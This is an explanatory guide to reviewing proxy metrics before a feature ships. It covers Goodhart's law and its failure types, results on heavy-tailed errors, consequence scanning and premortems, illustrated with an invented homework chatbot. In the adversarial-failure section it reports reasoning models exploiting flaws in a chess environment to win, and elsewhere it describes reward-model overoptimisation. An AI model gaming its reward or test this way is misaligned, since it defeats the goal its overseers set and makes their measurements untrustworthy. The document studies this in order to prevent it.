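# Reviewing the Consequences of Metric Optimisation Before a Feature Ships

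## What a consequence review is and where it falls in building a feature

A consequence review is a structured check, before release, of what a software feature will cause. It covers the effects the team wants and those it wants to avoid, including what happens if the metric used to judge the feature rises a great deal, which ordinary testing tends to skip. Product teams have no standard name for this check, but parts of it happen under other names in design workshops, model evaluations and launch meetings.

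The check matters because teams seldom measure their *goal*, which is what they want for users or the business. Goals are usually hard to measure directly, so teams instead use a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity such as clicks, minutes spent in an app or thumbs-up ratings.

Suppose a team runs a homework chatbot for school students and wants to add suggested follow-up questions. After each answer, the student would see a few further questions and could send one by tapping it. The goal is for students to understand the material. The metric is messages per student per week, currently 10, and a tapped suggestion counts as a message. This metric is reasonable because a student who asks a second and a third question is often working something out. The team can also check the count the next morning, whereas measuring understanding would take a test and probably a term of waiting.

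Real teams use proxies for much the same reason. Chou's *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) describes the problem at Netflix. A subscription service can see which members stay, but most product changes affect retention so slightly that only a very large A/B test would detect the difference, so experimenters look at engagement instead. (An *A/B test* is a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one.) Provenzano's *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), a paper from the online retailer Zalando, reports that across 262 past experiments, only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the business goal was real, and the rest was sampling error. Better statistics would help with that, but some information isn't available in time. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*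 (2022) gives the example of academic journals, which would ideally know whether a study will replicate before they accept it.

A proxy metric can serve its goal well for years while nobody tries very hard to raise it. That can change with *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard people, experiments or algorithms select for a higher value of the metric. A *Goodhart failure* occurs when pushing the metric up stops serving the goal or damages it. There are several types of Goodhart failure, with different causes.

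### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart is a British economist who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that some breakdown was to be expected after the oil shock, but that the worst cases seemed to be the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Britain had similar trouble after it changed its policy in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the new policy "troublesome and at times unhappy" to operate.

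At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that a regularity economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this more or less as a joke and based it on only limited observations. McIntyre (2000) cites the explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, so a bank under a limit on one kind of money can do its business in another. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, and may change their own behaviour or ignore others' manipulation of the figure.

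The best-known wording came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following an earlier restatement by Keith Hoskin.

Strathern's wording is broader and stronger than Goodhart's. Goodhart predicted that a statistical relationship between two quantities will tend to weaken once an authority uses one of them to control the other. Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Strathern's wording applies to any measure, with or without statistics, and drops the "tend to".

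For a product team the older version is more useful, because it identifies the evidence that stops being reliable. Suppose the homework team finds that students who send more messages get better marks. Nobody was trying to make students send messages when that data was collected, and the relationship may not hold once the team tries. Strathern's version is easier to remember but too strong. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) compares cases from neuroscience, economics and ecology, and notes that the failure is often only partial. Provenzano's archive of past product experiments is also mildly reassuring. Among 69 candidate proxies, those most closely tied to the business goal among customers also tended to track it across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The experiments were presumably not attempts to push any proxy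 to its limit, but they suggest that a team should check whether its metric is bad rather than assume it is.

### What does the optimising

Pressure to optimise a metric can come from a team with a target, repeated A/B tests, a recommender system, or model training. A single feature may be subject to all four at once.

The oldest case of metric optimisation is a team with a target. If the homework team has promised more messages by the end of the quarter, its members will think of ways to get them, such as bigger buttons, more suggestions, or perhaps answers that stop one step short so that the student has to ask again. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. People at least have a chance to notice a bad idea and drop it.

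Repeated A/B tests can produce the same drift without anyone intending it. Chou analyses a common rule, under which a team launches a change whenever its measured effect on the chosen metric is significantly above zero. The product with that change then becomes the baseline for the next test. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) reports that Google ran more than 17,000 live experiments on its search engine in 2019 and made about 3,600 launches. Google also looked at many metrics and at human ratings, so it was not selecting on a single number. If the invented homework team selected on message count alone and kept twenty changes that each raised it by 2%, the weekly count would go from 10 to almost 15 without anyone deciding that students ought to send 15 messages. *PROXIMA* (2026) gives the standard example of where this can lead, which is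 clickbait that raises the click rate while satisfaction falls.

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react. In the chatbot, it would choose from a pool of possible follow-up questions and show each student the ones they are most likely to tap. It would choose separately for every student and every answer, and would continue to do so after launch without further meetings or approval.

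The last source is a model trained on a *reward signal*, a score used in training to make higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them according to several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes that in this kind of training the measure is the target by definition. If the homework team rewarded its model for each further message, the model could learn any phrasing that keeps students replying, including phrasing no designer would have thought of.

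Reviewers should therefore note, early in the review, which of these will act on a feature. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other, so designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face. A count of messages that is good enough for a monthly report may be a poor training target for a model.

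### The stages of a feature

Most features go through an idea, a written design, the build, offline evaluation, an A/B test, a launch decision and then monitoring, though small teams combine some of these stages. A review can change something at every stage. The costs below are rough guesses for the invented chatbot, meant mainly to show how they grow.

At the **idea** stage, the feature is only a sentence, such as "students should get suggested follow-up questions". A review takes an hour of conversation and can still change the goal, the metric, or whether to build the feature at all. But there is no behaviour to observe yet, so reviewers can only guess at it. Workshop methods such as Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* are used first at this stage, then again during planning and feature creation.

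The **written design** specifies what the suggestions look like, who sees them and what counts as a message. The team could still choose to count only messages that students type themselves, or to add a two-question quiz at the end of a topic. Either change would take an afternoon of rewriting. This is probably the easiest time to fix a bad metric, because the logging, the dashboards and the later tests all depend on its definition.

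During the **build**, engineers turn the design into working code. Reviewers can still ask for a cap on suggestions, a switch that turns them off, or logs that separate tapped messages from typed ones. Each takes a few days to add. The logs are worth that time because nobody can collect the missing data later.

**Offline evaluation** is a test on stored data, simulated users or prepared prompts, with no live users. It is the first stage at which the team can see how the feature behaves. According to Sullivan, raters at Google see two pages of results for each of a few hundred sample searches, one from the current system and one with the proposed change, and judge how well each page meets the searcher's need. OpenAI tests new models on prepared datasets and asks experienced staff to spend time talking to them. After a review at this stage, the team can change the test prompts, the ranking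 rule or the model's training. Another round of training might take the homework team two or three weeks, but the feature has not yet harmed any students.

In the **A/B test**, some students get the feature. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users. A review can still lengthen the test, add a measure of understanding or stop the test altogether, but restarting it would take several weeks. Objecting also becomes harder once the number of messages has gone up, because the people who want to launch can point to the increase, while the people with doubts may have only a feeling.

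By the **launch decision**, the remaining options are yes, no, or yes with conditions, such as releasing to older students first. Some companies make this a *launch gate*, a point in the release process that a feature cannot pass without approval. Rejecting a feature at this stage discards months of work, and redesigning it means going back several stages.

**Monitoring** comes after release, so a review can affect it only by deciding in advance what the team will watch and what result would make it withdraw the feature. Withdrawal is slow even once it is agreed, and OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after deciding to pull an update in April 2025. Some effects also outlast the feature. If the suggestions have led students to tap through answers all term, removing the buttons in June will not help them with the exam.

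A feature is easier to change early in its development, but at that point the team has to guess at the consequences. That is a good reason to spread the review over several stages rather than hold it as a single meeting. A team that thinks about the metric at the design stage, then checks its guesses during offline evaluation and again before the launch decision, can make some changes while they are easy and others once it has evidence.

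### How it differs from security, privacy and legal checks

Many features already have to pass other checks before release, but these mostly cover different questions from a consequence review. Security reviewers check whether an attacker could break into the feature or misuse it. Privacy reviewers check what personal data the feature collects, who can see it and how long the company keeps it. Lawyers check whether the feature breaks a law or a contract, which can overlap with a consequence review where a law requires the company to assess effects on users.

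The suggested questions could pass all three. The buttons give an attacker no new way in, the chatbot already stores the messages, and we can suppose the lawyers find nothing to object to. None of this shows whether students who tap more understand less. A consequence review starts by assuming that there is no attacker, that nothing malfunctions, and that students use the feature as the team hoped.

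Even a company with an elaborate safety process can leave no one responsible for this question. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that the safety evaluations that could block a launch had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It did test how its models answered on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. But it had used its work on other misbehaviour by the model, such as deception, more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

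## Why a useful metric fails when it is pushed hard

When a metric stops tracking its goal, the right fix depends on the cause. Better statistics will help a team that has been picking lucky results, but they won't stop outsiders from gaming a ranking. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The list comes from Garrabrant's earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The paper's examples are mostly about basketball players, windmills and teachers, but all four causes also occur in product work, often together, and each raises a different question for a reviewer.

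### Regressional failure: the winner was partly lucky

Suppose the hypothetical homework team writes forty versions of its suggested questions and wants to keep the most helpful one. It can't observe helpfulness directly, so it ranks the versions by messages per student. A version can rank first because it is helpful or because it happened to go to a talkative group of students, and the winner probably benefited from both.

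Manheim and Garrabrant model this by treating the metric as the true value plus random noise. Write M = V + E, where V is how good a design really is, E is the error and M is the score the team sees. Let V and E be independent, each following a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Then M has variance 2, and the covariance of V and M is 1, because V is the only part they share. For normal variables, the expected V at a given score is:

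expected V = M × (covariance of V and M) ÷ (variance of M) = M × 1/2

A design that scores M = 4 therefore has an expected V of 2 and an expected error of 2. V has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around that estimate, so the design still has about a 99.8% chance of being better than average. If the metric were noisier, with an error variance of 4, the same score would imply an expected V of only 0.8.

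*Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that if this is the only problem, the team should still choose the top-scoring design, because every lower-scoring design also has a lower expected value. But the team's forecast will be too high, since a team that promises 4 will deliver about 2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this overestimate as unavoidable with any inexact metric. In Provenzano's data from Zalando, only about a tenth of the variation was real, so by the same arithmetic a measured gain of 4% would shrink to about 0.4%, if such effects are roughly normal and average close to zero.

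A reviewer can ask how much of the gain would appear in a second measurement. Repeating the same test on new students removes the luck of the original sample, but it won't reveal a design that reliably gets students to send more messages without helping them. Detecting that requires a second measure with different faults from the first, so a short quiz would be more useful here than another week of counting messages.

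### Extremal failure: nobody has seen users there before

The calculation above assumes that the metric relates to the true value in the same way at a score of 4 as at a score of 1. Extremal failure happens when that assumption fails because the metric has moved outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). It also describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply.

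Suppose nearly all students using the homework chatbot send it between 5 and 20 messages a week, and within this range, more messages go with better marks. Extending a straight line through the data would predict excellent marks at 60 messages, but no student has sent that many, and one who did might be pasting in every problem instead of attempting it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways such a prediction can be wrong. The true relationship may be a curve that looks straight over the range of the data. Or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can handle and its readings become too low.

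More data from ordinary use won't help much with either, since it will mostly come from the same range. A reviewer should ask how high the metric would go if the feature succeeded far more than expected, and whether the team knows anything about users at that level. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends picking an option with a high value of the metric, but not one so high that it falls outside the range already observed. A limit on suggestions per evening would be a crude way of doing this.

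### Causal failure: the number rose by the wrong route

Students who send more messages may get better marks because keen students do both. Putting bigger buttons under each answer would then raise the message count without changing keenness or marks. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a nearly identical case, in which a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

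Chatbots are another example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A model trained on a score that reflects this pattern can produce longer answers that are no better. The paper also measured how quality changes as optimisation continues.

The value of a higher metric depends on how the change raises it. If the team rewrites its explanations so that students become curious, messages and understanding may both go up. But the same rise from 10 messages to 13 can be valuable or worthless, and the dashboard would look identical in both cases. The reviewer therefore needs to ask how the feature will raise the metric, and whether it will do so by improving something the team cares about. An A/B test can answer this if the team measures the goal as well as the metric.

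*Goodhart Taxonomy* includes a diagnostic for causal failure: it disappears when people only select cases where the metric is already high and do not try to raise it. A school that gave a maths prize to its most active chatbot users would probably pick decent mathematicians, but it would not get more of them by making everyone active. Garrabrant thought that people mostly avoid such naive errors and had trouble finding an example that didn't sound silly. That seems too generous to product teams, which can easily adopt a metric because it correlates with retention among existing users.

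### Adversarial failure: someone else wants the number to rise

If the homework team let textbook publishers write the suggested questions and showed whichever ones got the most taps, publishers paid for each tap would soon learn to write teasers. They would not need to break any rules, and the ranking would still work as designed. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which fits the story of financial institutions inventing new assets to get around a limit on the old ones.

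The company's own employees may also have an interest in the number. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for failures in which the owner of a metric creates that interest by paying for results. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them. A product manager whose bonus depends on the number of messages has an incentive similar to the breeders'.

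An AI model can also manipulate its score deliberately. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this as beyond the ability of the models in its experiments. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites reasoning models that were told to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

Reviewers can ask how each group with a stake in the metric could most easily raise it. Manheim's remedies include keeping the metric secret, randomising it, using several metrics at once and choosing the metric afterwards. Secrecy reduces fairness and trust, and it doesn't help when a model trains directly on the score.

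*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both points are fair, but they matter less in a review because, if a failure fits two categories, reviewers ask the questions for both.

### How the size of the errors decides the outcome

Regressional failure makes a team's gain smaller than expected, but in the example above more optimisation still produced better designs. That result depends on how the errors are distributed, especially on the *tails* of the distribution, which describe how often very large errors occur. Under a normal distribution, they almost never occur. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a constant factor, so very large errors continue to appear. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024),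 in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens to the goal under several error distributions, mostly with errors that are independent of the goal.

An example shows how much the tails of a metric's error distribution matter. Suppose each design has a true value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and three metrics measure it with differently shaped error distributions. All three errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, so across all designs each metric has the same correlation with the true value, about 0.82. A team keeps only the designs that score highest on one of these metrics. The figures are the average true value of the designs it keeps.

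| Designs the team keeps | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (exponent 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 20% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Top 0.3% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Top 0.03% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

With normal errors, further optimisation keeps helping, though with diminishing returns. With exponential errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail, it stops helping once the team is choosing from about the top fifth of designs. With power-law errors, it does harm, and the team loses most of its earlier gain. No true value exceeds 1, so a score of 4 in this last case must include an error of at least 3. Most of the score is then error, and the design is not much better than a random one.

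The correlation is the same in all three columns, so it can't be used to predict any of this. A cautious trial can even be misleading, because at the top 20% the metric with power-law errors looks like the best of the three.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective a team can safely be at a given correlation when errors have heavy tails. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are best read as warnings rather than exact thresholds. In the power-law column above, the rule puts the limit at roughly the top 69%, but the average true value keeps rising until about the top 14%. The goal's own tail also matters. If a few designs are enormously better than the rest, and such designs are more common than errors of that size, a high score usually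 indicates a great design. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where both tails follow power laws but the error's is heavier, harm appears only when selecting about one design in four million.

In the table, even the worst outcome is no lower than 0.5, the value of picking at random. Independent errors can cancel the benefit of optimising but can't make the result worse than not optimising. The result can be worse only if the largest errors occur on the worst designs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that under such conditions the expected goal can fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give a case in which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the power-law error has a lighter tail, so a lighter tail is not necessarily safer. This kind of dependence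 between error and quality is easy to imagine for a chatbot, because users send extra messages when a version gives them only half an answer.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a "benign" outcome, which occurs when the metric's errors are normally distributed and vary less than the goal. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between metric and goal among the top-scoring designs falls towards zero, but the goal keeps rising. If a team finds almost no correlation among its ten top-scoring designs, that alone doesn't show that the metric has broken.

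El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a simulation that is closer to a product. A recommender system shows a user 100 items, and after each one the user says whether they wanted more or less of some quality. The user's taste gradually drifts towards what they have already seen. The metric is the satisfaction predicted by a model that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the metric and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best metric scored 986 for actual satisfaction, while the best available setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems, and their formula gives very high scores to near-perfect matches, which helps to explain the gap. The simulation does show that a metric based on wrong assumptions about how users change can select a very bad design.

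Maier and colleagues build on both sets of results, while acknowledging that the proofs cover only specific distributions. They argue that nobody can write down the full goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation. The argument is weaker for a narrow product. No formula captures what it means to understand fractions, but a teacher can test students on them, and a team can compare the test results with the metric for its highest-scoring designs.

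### When the metric leaves something out

A metric with no measurement error can still do damage if it covers only part of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that optimises some of the attributes people care about and ignores the rest. One example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. The example represents the limits on user attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to no more than 100.

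For example, suppose revenue starts at 1, quality at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus quality. Early on, there is slack to use up and some trades are worth making, so the system might reach a state where all four attributes are at 5 and the total is 20. But the metric can still rise. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the metric has risen from 4 to 14.1.

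Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions, optimising any fixed metric that omits an attribute eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. These assumptions fit real products to different degrees.

The attributes must compete for a shared limit, so that the system can always gain a little of what it counts by giving up some of what it doesn't. This is often true because a student has limited time in an evening, and minutes spent tapping suggestions can't be spent solving problems unaided. But some changes don't require this trade, since a faster app may give the student both more messages and more practice. The trades must also eventually lose more value than they gain, which is plausible wherever a twentieth message is worth less than the first.

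The theorem assumes that a metric is optimised completely and never changes. A product team running a few A/B tests each quarter falls far short of complete optimisation, and it can change its metric when it sees something odd. A recommender that retrains every night and a model in a training run both come closer to these conditions, because the metric stays fixed while the system searches far more options than any team would.

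Finally, the theorem assumes that an omitted attribute can fall very low. Real products usually limit the fall, since a bored student can close the chatbot. But the attribute may fall a long way before a student who has come to depend on the chatbot stops using it, and some losses, such as a school's trust, are hard to recover. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a typical app button, but it gives reasonable grounds for concern about an automated system that optimises one number for months.

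Relaxing the assumptions also suggests remedies. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant and the metric correctly values the attributes it includes, any gain in the metric is a real gain. In practice, a team can use *guardrail metrics*, which must not worsen beyond a stated limit, but it can only set them for things it has thought of. Alternatively, people can repeatedly update the metric to count whatever they care about most in the current state, letting the system make only small changes between updates. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes things no faster than people can react, so quarterly metric reviews are too slow for a recommender that changes every night.

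### Is Goodhart's law any use?

Business writer Cedric Chin argues in Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* that the law describes a phenomenon but gives no guidance on handling it. He also found the remedies in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification too academic. He prefers a list from quality control, which he credits to Brian Joiner. People under pressure to hit a target can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data, so managers should make distortion difficult and give people enough slack to improve the system.

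Chin's main example is Amazon, as described by two former executives, Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, in their book *Working Backwards*. When Amazon was expanding beyond books, it wanted a better selection of products and measured this by the number of new product pages. Retail teams added pages by the thousand. Sales did not rise, because few people wanted many of the new items, and the unsold stock filled the warehouses. Amazon changed the metric to page views, then to the percentage of views where the product was in stock, and finally to the percentage where it was in stock and ready for two-day shipping. It caught the problem in a weekly meeting where leaders check whether improving the metrics that teams can control still leads to the results the company wants.

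Goodhart's law is also arguably often wrong, because many metrics remain useful after they become targets. Provenzano's archive is some evidence for this. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that the law is about intermediate measures. Someone who counts smallpox cases to reduce smallpox is measuring the outcome directly, and counting them badly is a different problem. The argument seems mostly right, though even a direct measure of one outcome leaves out others.

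Chin is also right that the slogan doesn't tell a reviewer what to do. "This metric will fail" is too vague to test until someone says how far the metric will move and what will move it. Amazon's method also has limits, because it works after release and relies on a result that responds quickly. On Commoncog's forum, Chin describes driving a metric up for a few weeks and watching whether the result follows, which may well be long enough for sales to respond but is too short for exam marks.

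Before a launch, a team can instead name the range over which it will push its metric and ask what evidence would show that the metric is safe across that range. The homework team might expect suggestions to take students from 10 messages a week to 13, and later tuning to take them to 20. It needs to know what happens to students' understanding at 13, 16 and 20 messages when the increase comes from suggestions rather than keenness. Data from students who already send 20 messages can't show this, for the causal reasons above.

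The most direct evidence would come from an experiment with several versions of the feature, each pushing the metric a little harder, in which students take the same short quiz on unfamiliar problems. The team would need about 400 students per version to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in quiz scores. If scores rise up to 16 messages and are flat at 20, the team has a decent case for using the metric up to 16 and a reason to stop there. If scores fall, the team learns before the feature ships where pushing the metric starts to do harm.

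Averages can hide the rare, very large errors that cause the damage in the power-law case, so someone should also read individual conversations from the highest-scoring version. If 300 conversations picked at random include none in which the chatbot held back part of an answer, the true rate is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for a study aid, but not for something that could put a student in danger. The team should also check the things its metric omits, such as time spent on unaided work, since successful optimisation would reduce them.

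Four people now choose among a handful of hand-written designs. If a recommender that picks from a million generated questions later replaces them, the team would have to run the comparison again, even at the same 16 messages a week.

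## Asking at the design stage what the metric will reward

While a feature is still a written design, the team can work out on paper what its metric would reward, before it has the working software and hundreds of students needed to test several versions against each other. Most published methods for this have a group meet for about an hour to work through a list of questions. These questions tend to be about consequences in general, so the team has to add its own about the metric.

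### Consequence scanning

Doteveryone, a British think tank founded by Martha Lane Fox, released a workshop method called consequence scanning in 2019. Brown's *Responsible innovation* describes the research that led to it. People in technology companies usually considered consequences, but they did so alone, with a few colleagues after a meeting, or at the pub. Product development had no formal step for discussing them.

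A consequence scanning session includes a wider range of people than an ordinary planning meeting. Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019), which announced the method, recommends inviting the core team, user researchers, designers, security and risk staff, people who deal with customers, and someone from policy. A small startup can invite friends. *What is consequence scanning?* by mySociety, a British charity that builds software for reporting problems to local councils, also recommends including users of the service and the officials who run it.

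In Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*, the facilitator first explains the focus and posts the consequences the team intends. Participants then silently write down any other consequences they can think of, stick their notes on the wall and group similar ones. Afterwards, they get more quiet time to add ideas prompted by other people's notes.

Next, the group sorts the consequences by what it can do about them. "Act" is for things the team can change itself, "influence" is for things someone else controls but the team can affect, and "monitor" is for things beyond its reach that it should understand better. Participants then vote with sticky dots on which good consequences to concentrate on and which bad ones to reduce. The vote covers both intended and unintended consequences, since either kind can be good or bad. Finally, the group discusses the "act" pile, looks for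 quick fixes and assigns each job to someone.

The main output is a written log of the answers and of who will act on them. Doteveryone suggests feeding it into the team's existing backlog and planning sessions. Designers on GOV.UK Forms, a British government service for making online forms, ran a session of Doteveryone's method in 2023, sorted the problems into those to solve now, next or later, and turned the results into tickets. Without a step like this, the team probably won't act on its notes.

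People who have used the method disagree about how long it should take. Brown, who created it at Doteveryone, advises never going beyond 45 minutes to an hour. The software consultancy Thoughtworks recommends an hour and a half to two hours in its guide to such tools, *Responsible tech playbook* (2021), because shorter sessions can feel rushed. The GOV.UK Forms designers took an hour and afterwards wanted more time for discussion. Salesforce's *The Build with Intention Toolkit* (2021) has a sensible compromise, with an hour for ideas and a separate half-hour for deciding what to do about them.

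Salesforce, which sells business software, made other changes too. Participants write a list of consequences before they arrive. The group then places its notes on a grid with intended and unintended along one side and positive and negative along the other, so harms the team intends have their own box. The topic must also be narrow, such as a new app that routes field workers to their appointments, while "a digital transformation of our marketing tools" is too broad. mySociety added causal mapping, in which the group draws arrows from each consequence to the ones it leads to, to find where one fix would prevent several harms.

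Practitioners also disagree about when to hold the session. Digital Catapult's post argues for holding it early, because people think more critically about work they have not yet done. But mySociety found that very early sessions produce vague consequences and let people bring in their own assumptions, and the GOV.UK Forms designers likewise found the method not much use for undefined ideas. For questions about a metric, a later session is better, because nobody can work out what would raise the number of messages until the design specifies what counts as a message.

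Brown recommends repeating the session whenever the idea changes. For a metric, the changes that matter most are a new counting rule and a new source of optimisation pressure.

The evidence that consequence scanning prevents harm is thin. Three months after the release, Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Making Waves* offered a chief executive's testimonial and a favourable comment from an anonymous survey. Salesforce quotes a participant who realised during a workshop that the most obvious benefits of a product went to Salesforce and its customers rather than to the end user. Comments like these suggest that people find the sessions useful, but they don't show whether the harms participants listed were the ones that later occurred.

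### Adding the metric question

Consequence scanning has to work for any product, so its prompts are general. Salesforce's *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* lists some of them, including how the product could affect wellbeing and relationships, and what it would do to communities if everyone in the world used it. A team could answer all of these without mentioning how it will judge the feature's success.

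In Brown's own demonstration, the group considered an invented children's game that lets players post photos of themselves with their high scores. The group listed the risks as online predators, the work of moderating every image, a competitive culture, addictive behaviour and harm to schoolwork. That is a decent list for a short exercise, but it doesn't cover the design decisions the team might well make later if the company judged the feature by photos posted. The easiest way to get more photos would be to ask for one after every round, or to hold back the next level until the child posted.

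Thoughtworks reprints a set of prompts, the Tarot Cards of Tech, that comes closer to addressing what a metric will reward. It includes cards on what happens when 100 million people use a product and on what using it "too much" would look like. But even these cards are about use, and a metric can rise a long way without an increase in the use people want.

A team can therefore add one more question: "If this number rose tenfold, what are the cheapest ways it could happen?"

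The group imagines a tenfold rise, without predicting one, because almost any team can explain a 10% rise as good news. A student who now sends 10 messages a week might send 11 because the explanations have become more interesting, but hardly anyone becomes curious enough to send 100. The group has to look for other causes for a rise that large. For a metric that can't rise tenfold, such as the share of answers rated thumbs-up, the group can imagine it at 100% instead.

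Optimisation tends to find whatever improves the metric with the least effort, and that depends on what is doing the optimising. A team with a deadline can easily make a button bigger, which is not an option for a recommender system that can only reorder suggestions.

It helps to write the metric as a product of its parts before listing anything. Suppose the 10 weekly messages in the invented homework chatbot break down like this:

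10 messages = 2 evenings × 2 problems per evening × 2.5 messages per problem

A tenfold rise could come from any of the three factors. Students can't work twenty evenings a week and are unlikely to do twenty problems an evening, but one line in the model's instructions, telling it to give a tenth of the answer at a time, would be enough to produce 25 messages per problem. The group has found the metric's weakest point with simple arithmetic. It can then look at smaller rises in the other factors, such as a third evening a week prompted by reminders.

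For each way on the list, the group asks whether students would understand more if it happened. Every metric can be raised in some bad ways, so finding one is no reason to abandon the metric. It is more useful to compare the easiest good way with the easiest bad one. In the chatbot, making explanations good enough to provoke real questions might take a term, while chopping up the answers takes a minute. With a gap that large, a team under pressure is quite likely to end up using the bad way, even if nobody intends to.

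### The premortem

People who can see a bad way to raise a metric may not want to mention it in front of the colleague whose metric it is. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem, described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), for this kind of problem. After briefing the team on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, especially those it would normally seem tactless to mention. Then each person reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

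Klein's best example comes from a project to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. In the premortem, a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already created a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People on the team already knew about both the problem and its solution, and the premortem got them to talk about them.

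Klein bases the method on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein writes that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers counted reasons. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. The result suggests that a team that would normally list ten risks would list about thirteen using the method, but the extra three could all be worthless.

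Later studies come closer to testing quality. Collins describes one by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming, and an expert panel scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project in which serious problems had taken people by surprise, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying those problems. The last finding is the most persuasive for the method because it compares the teams' lists with problems that actually occurred, but it comes from a single engineering scenario.

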